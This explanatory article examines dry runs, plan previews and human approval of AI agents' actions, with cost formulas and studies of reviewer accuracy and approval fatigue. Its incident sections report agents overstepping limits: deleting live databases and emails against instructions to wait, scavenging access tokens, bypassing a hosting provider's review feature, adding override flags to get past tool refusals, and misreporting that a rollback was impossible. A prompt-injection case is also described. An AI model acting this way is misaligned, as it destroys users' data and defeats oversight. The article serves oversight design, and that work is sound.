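The fix is to approve the 312 accounts themselves. During the rehearsal, the harness can use `RETURNING` to get each account's identifier and save the list outside the transaction, where the rollback won't erase it. The nine new accounts aren't on the list, so the real run can't delete them.

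A fixed list can go out of date in the other direction. If the company turned one of the 312 accounts into a real customer's account during that hour, the list would still include it. The approved accounts may also have acquired new orders, which the cascade would delete. A careful harness would therefore run the real deletion like this:

1. Open a transaction and delete only the accounts that are on the approved list and still match the original condition.
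2. Compare the table counts again.
3. Commit if the deletion removed 312 accounts and 4,870 orders, and nothing from any other table.
4. Otherwise, roll back and show the reviewer what has changed.

The harness could avoid the gap by keeping the first transaction open until the reviewer answered. But anyone who needed to update one of those accounts might have to wait the whole hour, so this is practical only if approval takes seconds.

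Terraform's saved plans have much of this protection built in. HashiCorp warns that other changes can make a speculative plan wrong and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. A saved plan has a fixed set of changes, and Terraform won't apply it if Terraform's own records have changed since the plan was made. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user explained to kansberry that Terraform numbers each new version of its records, stores the current number in the plan, and compares it with the latest number when someone applies the plan.

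That check can be both too strict and too lax. A change to an unrelated server in the same records makes the plan stale, so a busy team may have to plan and approve repeatedly. But if someone alters a server by hand through the cloud provider's website, Terraform's records don't change until it next refreshes them, so the number still matches.

Kubernetes can make a similar check on each object. Every saved object has a version that changes with each update. If an agent's update includes the version the reviewer saw, and the object has since changed, Kubernetes rejects the update with a conflict error. Some kinds of update don't require a version, so the harness should add one.

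For a service without such checks, the harness can store the exact request. For an email, it would store the text and the individual recipients, because a mailing list's members can change between approval and sending. If a delay makes a new preview necessary, the harness can compare it with the approved one and ask the reviewer again only if the two previews differ.

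## Which errors does checking before acting catch, and what does it save?

It takes work to build a harness that locks a list of 312 accounts, counts the rows in every table and checks again before committing, and someone still has to read the result. The effort is worthwhile only if agents make errors that the preview would expose, and if the harm from those errors outweighs the work of checking.

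### Four kinds of error

The table sorts agents' errors into four kinds. The examples of a misread request, a wrong target and excessive initiative come from incidents that Anthropic published in March 2026.

| Error | Example | Preview likely to expose it | Preview likely to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | Asked to "clean up old branches", the agent sets out to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local ones | A prose plan that states where the branches are | A bare command, if the reader can't tell what its pattern matches |
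| Wrong target | Asked to "cancel my job", the agent picks the running job with the most similar name | A change list with the job's full name and owner | A prose plan to "cancel the user's job" |
| Initiative beyond the request | After a deployment fails a preliminary check, the agent tries again with an option that skips the check | The exact command, just before it runs | Any plan written before the check failed |
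| Correct plan, badly executed | The agent writes a clean-up script that also deletes files outside the intended folder | A change list from the script itself, or a run on an isolated copy | A prose plan, because the plan is right |

Excessive initiative is the hardest of these to preview. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. A plan written at the start wouldn't have mentioned this search, because nobody expected the error. A harness that requires approval only for changes would also have allowed it, since reading a file changes nothing. The first approval prompt would have come when the agent tried to use a token it had found, and that command might have looked like an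 ordinary login.

A preview seldom shows why an agent is making an error. An agent might propose to email a customer list to a stranger because it misread the request or because of a prompt injection. The preview would show the same recipient in both cases, and the reviewer should refuse both.

### When a review pays for itself

On average, a review saves more than it costs when

p·d·(L − k) > r + (1 − p)·f·w

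The values below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the task contains a serious error | 2% |
| d | Chance that the reviewer catches the error | 60% |
| L | Loss if the error takes effect | $5,000 |
| k | Cost of fixing the plan instead | $50 |
| r | Cost of the review | $5 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer objects to a task with no serious error | 10% |
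| w | Cost of such a false alarm | $20 |

Without a review, the average loss per task is p·L, or $100. Each review costs r. If the reviewer catches an error, the organisation also pays k but avoids L, which gives the left side of the formula. If the reviewer objects to a task that is fine, the organisation pays w on top of r.

In this example, the review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $4,950, or $59.40, and costs $5 + 0.98 × 0.1 × $20, or about $7. The organisation is roughly $52 better off per task. It still loses $40 per task on average to errors that the reviewer misses.

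If the reviewer barely looks at the plan and d falls to 5%, the saving drops to $4.95, which is less than the review costs. The review breaks even at a catch rate of about 7%. It also loses money if the worst outcome is cheap, since with L at $100 and d back at 60%, it saves only 60 cents. A very rare error can still justify a review if it is costly enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million gives a saving of about $60.

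Asking a reviewer about every tool call usually costs more than it saves. Suppose the 2% risk is spread evenly over 40 calls, and the reviewer's attention costs only 50 cents per prompt. Each prompt would then save about $1.50 but cost about $2.50, mostly because of false alarms. In practice, risk is rarely spread so evenly. If one of the 40 calls deletes data and carries nearly all the risk, reviewing that call alone saves almost as much as reviewing all of them.

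A stricter reviewer tends to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Anthropic measured this trade-off in its automatic reviewer. The fast first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. With the invented values above, the fast stage alone would be the better choice, because catching the extra errors saves about $10 per task and the extra false alarms cost less than $2. But Anthropic's reviewer judges single tool calls, nearly all of them harmless, so p is far smaller and false alarms matter more. The miss rates are also rough, since they come from only 52 examples.

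The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000, although the first could bankrupt a small company. It also uses a single number for d, when d depends on the kind of preview. For example, even a careful reader of a prose plan may have almost no chance of spotting a wrong target. L depends on how much the organisation can undo, so a backup that restores everything in a minute could make a review unnecessary.

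### Do errors cost more to fix later?

The gap between L and k brings to mind an old rule of thumb in software engineering, that an error costs far more to fix the longer it stays in a project. If the rule held generally, catching an agent's mistakes at the planning stage would nearly always be well worth the effort. The best-known evidence is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. For large projects, it shows the cost of a fix rising about 100-fold even before the software reaches its users.

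In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the belief that errors are harder to fix later, and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. Boehm's figures came from large 1970s systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies, and the underlying data are not available. One later article listed nine studies in support of the effect, but only Boehm's used data from real projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

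The researchers then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small or medium-sized. The median team had six people, and the median project lasted 61 days. Developers logged their working time, the stage where each error arose and the stage where they removed it. The table gives the median time to fix an error, in minutes.

| Where the error arose | Fixed in a review at that stage | Fixed in system testing |
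|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 13 |

None of these increases was statistically significant. Only errors from the planning stage took significantly longer to fix when found later, with fixes taking 8 minutes in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing, when developers test individual parts of a program. The most time-consuming fixes did not take vastly longer in later stages either. For requirements errors, the 90th percentile rose from 42 minutes in a requirements review to 126 in system testing.

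The study has important limits. Its data stop before delivery and so exclude errors that reached customers. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies also reported steep increases before delivery, which should have appeared in their data. All the projects also used the same development process, which aims to remove risks early and was created by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers conclude only that the effect is not universal, and suggest it may still hold for very large systems.

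For an agent, whether a late fix means correcting work or repairing damage matters more than how late it comes. If an agent makes a poor edit to a file under version control, correcting it afterwards may take little more effort than correcting the plan, and the agent can do much of the work. L and k are then almost equal, so there is little reason to review the edit in advance. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the mistake becomes much harder to repair as soon as the command runs, however long it had been in the plan. An organisation should therefore estimate L for the particular action rather than assume that every late correction takes 100 times as much effort.

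### Accidents after an instruction to wait

We can't estimate p from news reports, because they seldom cover tasks that go well or errors that reviewers catch. The reports do show what a reviewer would have needed to see. Whether a dry run would have prevented a given accident is a matter of judgement, because nobody can replay the event with one in place.

In July 2025, the agent on Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database, which holds an application's live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, forbidding any changes. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". As Vanlightly recounts, the agent then told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack considered the uproar overblown because Replit had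 backups and could restore a project with one click.

An enforced preview would very probably have prevented the deletion. Lemkin wasn't expecting any changes, so even a vague request to alter the database would have stood out. Another instruction to show previews would have added little, because Lemkin had already asked for them and the agent went ahead without one.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode, as Fortune (2025) reported. The mode's later history shows how easily such a protection can fall short:

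- Replit (2025) launched a plan mode in September. Replit's guide promised that the agent would not change any files in this mode, but a promise about files doesn't necessarily cover a database.
- In April 2026, Replit (2026) fixed a fault in the mode. If a user had turned it on after sending the first message, the software had silently ignored the switch. A user could have thought the agent was only planning when it was free to build.
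- Replit has since dropped the switch. Replit's current guide tells users to ask for a plan in ordinary language and to "say explicitly when you want a plan without changes". It describes no block on changes, so users may again depend on the kind of instruction that failed Lemkin.

The separate databases are the stronger remedy, because an agent with no access to the live data while it is building can't delete that data, however it interprets its instructions.

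The second accident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. Yue was running an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real, larger inbox it began deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

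Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were deleted, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reported "hundreds", but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. *Incident 1542* also includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction to wait when its software shortened the conversation.

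Yue had in effect asked for a dry run, since the agent was only supposed to list suggestions, but nothing enforced that limit. With read-only access to the mailbox, the agent could have made the same suggestions but not deleted anything. The problem had not appeared during weeks of successful use on the test inbox, perhaps because that inbox was smaller and the conversation never became long enough to need shortening.

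### A deletion in the middle of another task

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives another from Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

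The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before they go live. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses, but the token worked for every operation on the account, including deletions. One request removed the volume that held the live data, which took nine seconds, according to Crane.

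The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the token creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose.

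A plan approved at the start would not have prevented this accident, because the task didn't involve deleting anything and the agent decided to delete the volume only after it hit the mismatch. A prose preview just before the deletion might have been misleading. When Crane asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation isn't a reliable record of how it reached a decision, but if this one is right, the preview would have proposed deleting a staging volume, which sounds fairly harmless.

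The exact command would have been more useful. It contained the operation's name, `volumeDelete`, and a string of letters and digits that identified the volume. Nothing in it indicated that the volume held live data. But Crane hadn't asked for any deletion, and could have refused the request for that reason alone.

Only Railway's systems could have matched the identifier to the live database. Railway had a feature that collects proposed changes for review before they take effect, but the agent bypassed it by sending its request directly to an older part of Railway's API. To stop that request, Cursor's harness would have had to hold back a general-purpose command that can contact any website.

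A user who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer lost a volume in the same way. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee pointed out that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the programming interface.

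### A sound plan and a faulty script

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The most detailed figures come from a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), which says nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

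According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-option data and told it to work only on copies. The first ten went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs. An existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first.

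The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed these to the live project and deleted files there. It logged 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

The plan to delete the old mirror and build a new one was reasonable, and a reviewer would probably have approved it. Reading the script would have helped only someone who knew how its delete function handled junctions.

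A dry run could have caught the error, but only if it used the same code as the deletion. If the script had first listed the files without deleting them, the list would have had 55,550 entries, more than seven times as many as the mirror held, and anyone who knew the mirror's approximate size would have stopped there. The total would have been a better clue than the individual entries, because files reached through a junction have paths that begin with the mirror's own folder, so they look like part of the mirror. If the agent had made the list with a different tool that skips junctions, the list would have had 7,332 entries and looked correct.

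Rehearsing on another copy might have caused the same accident. If the new copy had kept the mirror's junctions, they would still have linked to the live files, and the rehearsal would have deleted them. The copy would also have needed to be isolated from the live files. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov points out that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs.

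### A comparison that emptied a database

In July 2026, a command meant for planning erased the contents of a developer's live database. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure.

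To make this comparison, Prisma may need a "shadow database", a disposable one in which it replays past changes. It empties this database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, including those for users and reviews. The developer restored much of the content from backups and other sources.

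Antipov lists dry runs among the precautions that would help in such cases, but here the preview itself caused the damage. A reviewer who recognised the live database's address in the command could have stopped it, but that would have taken unusual care because the command's name suggests that it only compares things. A database account without permission to delete would have been a better safeguard.

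Madden (2026), writing from inside the company that makes Prisma, argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that warnings do little to restrain agents. When a database tool refuses to run a destructive command unattended, its error message often includes the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option. Madden attributes one loss of 87 tables to this pattern, after a request that concerned a single field. The project's settings pointed at the live database, and the tool had no check to detect this.

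Prisma has since blocked agents from running its most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. Its new version, which Madden's article promotes, plans a change by comparing two written descriptions of the database instead of using a shadow database, so planning doesn't connect to any database.

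## How well do people judge the plans they are shown?

The worked example of a worthwhile review assumed a reviewer who catches 60% of serious errors. In experiments, people reviewing agents' proposals have caught between 14% and 76% of the bad ones. The rate seems to depend on what the reviewer can see, how common bad proposals are, and how many harmless requests came first. Evidence also suggests that people trust a tidy plan about as much whether it is right or wrong.

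### Trust in good and bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in an agent's work makes people better judges of it. The study gave 248 people an assistant for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one action at a time.

The experiment had a two-by-two design with about 60 people in each group. Half the participants could edit the plan, and half had to use it as written. Within each half, some people approved or corrected every action, while the others let the assistant run. Everyone reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the original plans had flaws and three were correct.

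The table, calculated from the study's results, covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Got a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
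| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, although the results ranged from always wrong to nearly always right. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. This limit was specific to the study's software. Participants had learned about it in a tutorial, but a plan that ignored it still looked sensible. The plan for Japan was fine, but the assistant usually later chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

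He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if someone trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted any other. Across the four groups, between 3% and 27% of people had calibrated trust in the flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% for the correct ones. The average was about 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. The measure is a little harsh. The credit card plan counted as flawed but still worked 78% of the time, so it wasn't foolish to trust it, as 79% of people did. The currency plan is more worrying, because nearly nine in ten people trusted it and it never worked.

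Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing raised correct results on the currency task from zero to about 12%, but it also made good plans worse. On the alarm task, correct results fell from about 92% to 79% when people could edit. Supervising the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised correct results from 6% to 23% among people who used the original plan. Across all six tasks, neither editing nor supervising reliably improved results or made people's trust more accurate.

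People who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident in the plan. People with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling good plans from bad. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models surpassed long ago, so its success rates are out of date. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but it would also write at least as fluently, so its remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

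### Explanations and second drafts

A reviewer who can't tell whether a plan is right might ask the agent to explain or improve it. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested both in a preliminary study with 30 people. The plans were for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Some came from a conventional planning program that was always right. The rest came from GPT-4o, and the study was set up so that half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong.

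People judged 76% of GPT-4o's plans correctly when they saw the plan alone, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. The improvement was statistically significant, but the explanations included the answer. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot had failed to move a particular ball. Anyone who believed every explanation would have scored 100%. The researchers also produced the explanations by hand, whereas an agent that explains its own plan may repeat its mistake in the explanation.

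In another version, people could pick a line of the plan and have the model rewrite everything from there. Their average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the plain version, but they judged 69% of plans correctly, compared with 76%. The study was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for plan-only modes, which encourage people to send plans back for another draft. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected and check it less critically, although the same model wrote both drafts.

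People can also prefer the less helpful of two plans. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) studied people who followed plans to answer questions, and found 129 cases in which most users did so. In one, the question involved the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan told the user to look up Stanton's "major films", and the other to look up the "biggest box office hit". The plans looked almost equally sensible before anyone ran the search. Users preferred the second, perhaps because it sounded livelier, but it sent five of them to an irrelevant page about *John Carter*.

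A better display doesn't necessarily make people's judgments more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's work that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who used it found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the paper's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. They were reviewing finished work, but people reviewing plans are probably prone to the same mistake, because a plan consists almost entirely of process.

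### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports large-scale data on real reviews. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. (An earlier Anthropic article reported a 93% approval rate for permission requests, compared with 97% in this one.) Anthropic thinks the gap suggests that people examine plans more closely.

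People may judge plans better than single commands, plausibly because plans give them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and lists of file changes among the most informative things a product can ask someone to approve. The common approval prompt, a raw command on a single line, is among the least informative. For example, a developer may have opinions about a plan to replace the login system but none about `npm install`.

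The two percentages are hard to compare, however, because a plan covers a whole task and a prompt covers only one command. Suppose a task produces 16 prompts and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one. The chance of at least one rejection is then 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. On that assumption, a user who reviewed plans and prompts equally carefully could produce both of Anthropic's figures.

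A rejection also doesn't mean that the user found a danger. Someone might reject a sound plan because they prefer a different library or have changed their mind about the feature. Rejection rates vary between products too. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites an earlier system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans. Neither rejection rate shows how well people judge plans. Measuring that would require establishing which plans were bad and then counting how many of those the users rejected.

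Felder and colleagues also interviewed ten software practitioners, whose accounts don't suggest very close reading. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through. One read at most a page before accepting a plan. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan, then read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

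This is a reasonable way to divide attention for code under version control, but a poor habit to carry over to a plan that deletes records or emails customers.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew which request was bad. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

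Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

With the hypothetical costs used earlier, a review saves money only if the reviewer catches more than about 7% of serious errors. A catch rate of 17% would therefore justify the review, but 5% would not.

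With more than a thousand testers, chance can't explain much of the result. There are better reasons for caution:

- The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command to delete a month of their own work has more reason to stop.
- The testers' skills are unclear. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", while the caption of its chart calls them "developers". Someone who can't read shell commands could miss a dangerous one without being tired or careless.
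- Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the moment for each tester. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall reflects who they were and not how tired they had become.
- Anthropic gives no figure for how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether the few who refused were careful or just cautious about everything.
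- Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent verification of the article's claims about prompt injection. Two independent experiments on approval found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did.

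In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

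| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad requests | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% |

These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different catch rates, but the frequency of bad requests is a strong candidate. People who find something wrong with every second or third request have good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers might answer dozens of prompts without finding anything wrong, which is closer to real work, where most requests are harmless. The higher catch rates in the other two experiments may therefore overstate how often people catch bad requests in everyday use.

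### How approval fatigue sets in

Researchers studied this problem in people who supervise machines long before language models existed. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, the person left to watch it and step in when it fails no longer gets the practice that would help them do so. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) summarises later research, which found that people monitor a reliable machine less closely, an effect known as automation complacency, and can lose track of what it is doing.

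Approval fatigue combines this complacency with habit. Each time someone approves a harmless command without reading it, the work continues and nothing bad happens. Reading the command would have taken longer and led to the same click. After a few hundred such prompts, approving becomes a reflex, and a dangerous request appears in the same box, with the same button, as the harmless ones. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about learning, through repeated confirmations, to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

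Earlier research found that people also watch automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, and much of the point of an agent is to free people to do other things. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

The same team found that complacency returned within minutes. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. In another two, the code visibly failed the checks. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

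Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group is very small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. This fits the complacency account well, since a visible failure made people more careful and a single success seems to have been enough to make them less careful again.

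When the programmers missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Skill with the programming language helped, as self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Organisations should therefore give important approvals to someone who knows the system the agent is about to change, even if that person has hardly used an agent.

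Warning people about the risks may not be enough to make them review actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about such problems surely doesn't make people careless, but the survey can't establish what does explain the gap.

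Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some of its actions without checking them. They may see the code as the product and approval prompts as interruptions, although a command can destroy data without leaving any trace in the code.

Many users eventually stop the prompts altogether. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions against treating such clicks as a sign of trust, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. This matters for staged autonomy, because a log of 500 approvals is weak evidence that an agent is reliable if nobody read the requests.

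### How to present a plan

The most direct remedy is to ask people for fewer decisions. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end of a long task with also checking it at a few points along the way. The agent paused at points chosen by weighing the time a check takes against the time lost if an error goes unnoticed. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred having these extra checks, which reduced the time needed to finish a task correctly by 13.5%. More pauses would not necessarily have been better. One person in an earlier part of the research would rather have done the whole job alone than check everything the agent did.

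Zhou and colleagues chose the pauses to save time, so an organisation that mainly wants to avoid permanent damage should place them differently. Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. In Yan's study, a second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually.

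People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was already waiting for an answer. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The rules themselves were rarely to blame, though setting them may have made people feel protected.

The remaining decisions therefore need to be easier to get right, and the best support for that comes from Hossain and colleagues. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

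Each of four groups saw a different amount of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

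In the last version, a line above the buttons showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The software generated this line from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account. The line didn't indicate whether the action broke the rule, so the reviewer still had to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final gain, from showing a statement of the combined effect instead of a log, may have been due to chance, since its plausible range includes no improvement. The statement also seemed to help less when the problem depended on several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether they saw the log or the statement.

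Better information takes longer to read, which is another reason to ask for approval less often. At 33 seconds each, 40 approvals would take 22 minutes, and few people would keep reading for that long. Two or three per task is realistic.

Surveys and incident reports also suggest that it helps to show users what a command will do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected lists of file changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, though they may be more careful people in general. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

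Finally, a preview should list irreversible steps first, regardless of when the agent will carry them out. No experiment here tested that layout, but someone who reads only the first page of a plan before accepting it would miss a permanent deletion on page three. If attention fades during a session, the most serious question should also come before the trivial ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

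A plan to clean up a database might begin with the agent's goals, continue with backups and checks, and mention only in its ninth step that it will remove old test accounts. For the clean-up described earlier, the first line should be "Permanently deletes 312 accounts and 4,870 orders", with both numbers computed by the database. The reviewer might still approve the plan too quickly, but would have seen that it deletes orders.

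## Do agents carry out the plan that was approved?

Suppose the reviewer reads that first line, checks the orders and approves the clean-up. In a typical coding agent, approval widens the agent's permissions but doesn't restrict it to the steps in the plan. The agent can skip steps, rearrange them or add something the reviewer never saw. Two studies from 2026 found that agents often depart from the plan in these ways.

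### Why a plan is only advice

An agent's model chooses each tool call based on the whole conversation so far, rather than working through a fixed list of commands as `make` does. The plan is only one part of that conversation. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a plan "only advisory and without enforcement".

Suppose the approved plan is to back up the database, delete the 312 accounts and then test the billing system. The backup fails because the disk is full. The plan doesn't cover full disks, so the model chooses its next step mainly from the error message. It might stop and ask, delete last month's backups to make room, or skip the backup and delete the accounts. All three are plausible responses to the error, but the last two remove a protection the reviewer was counting on.

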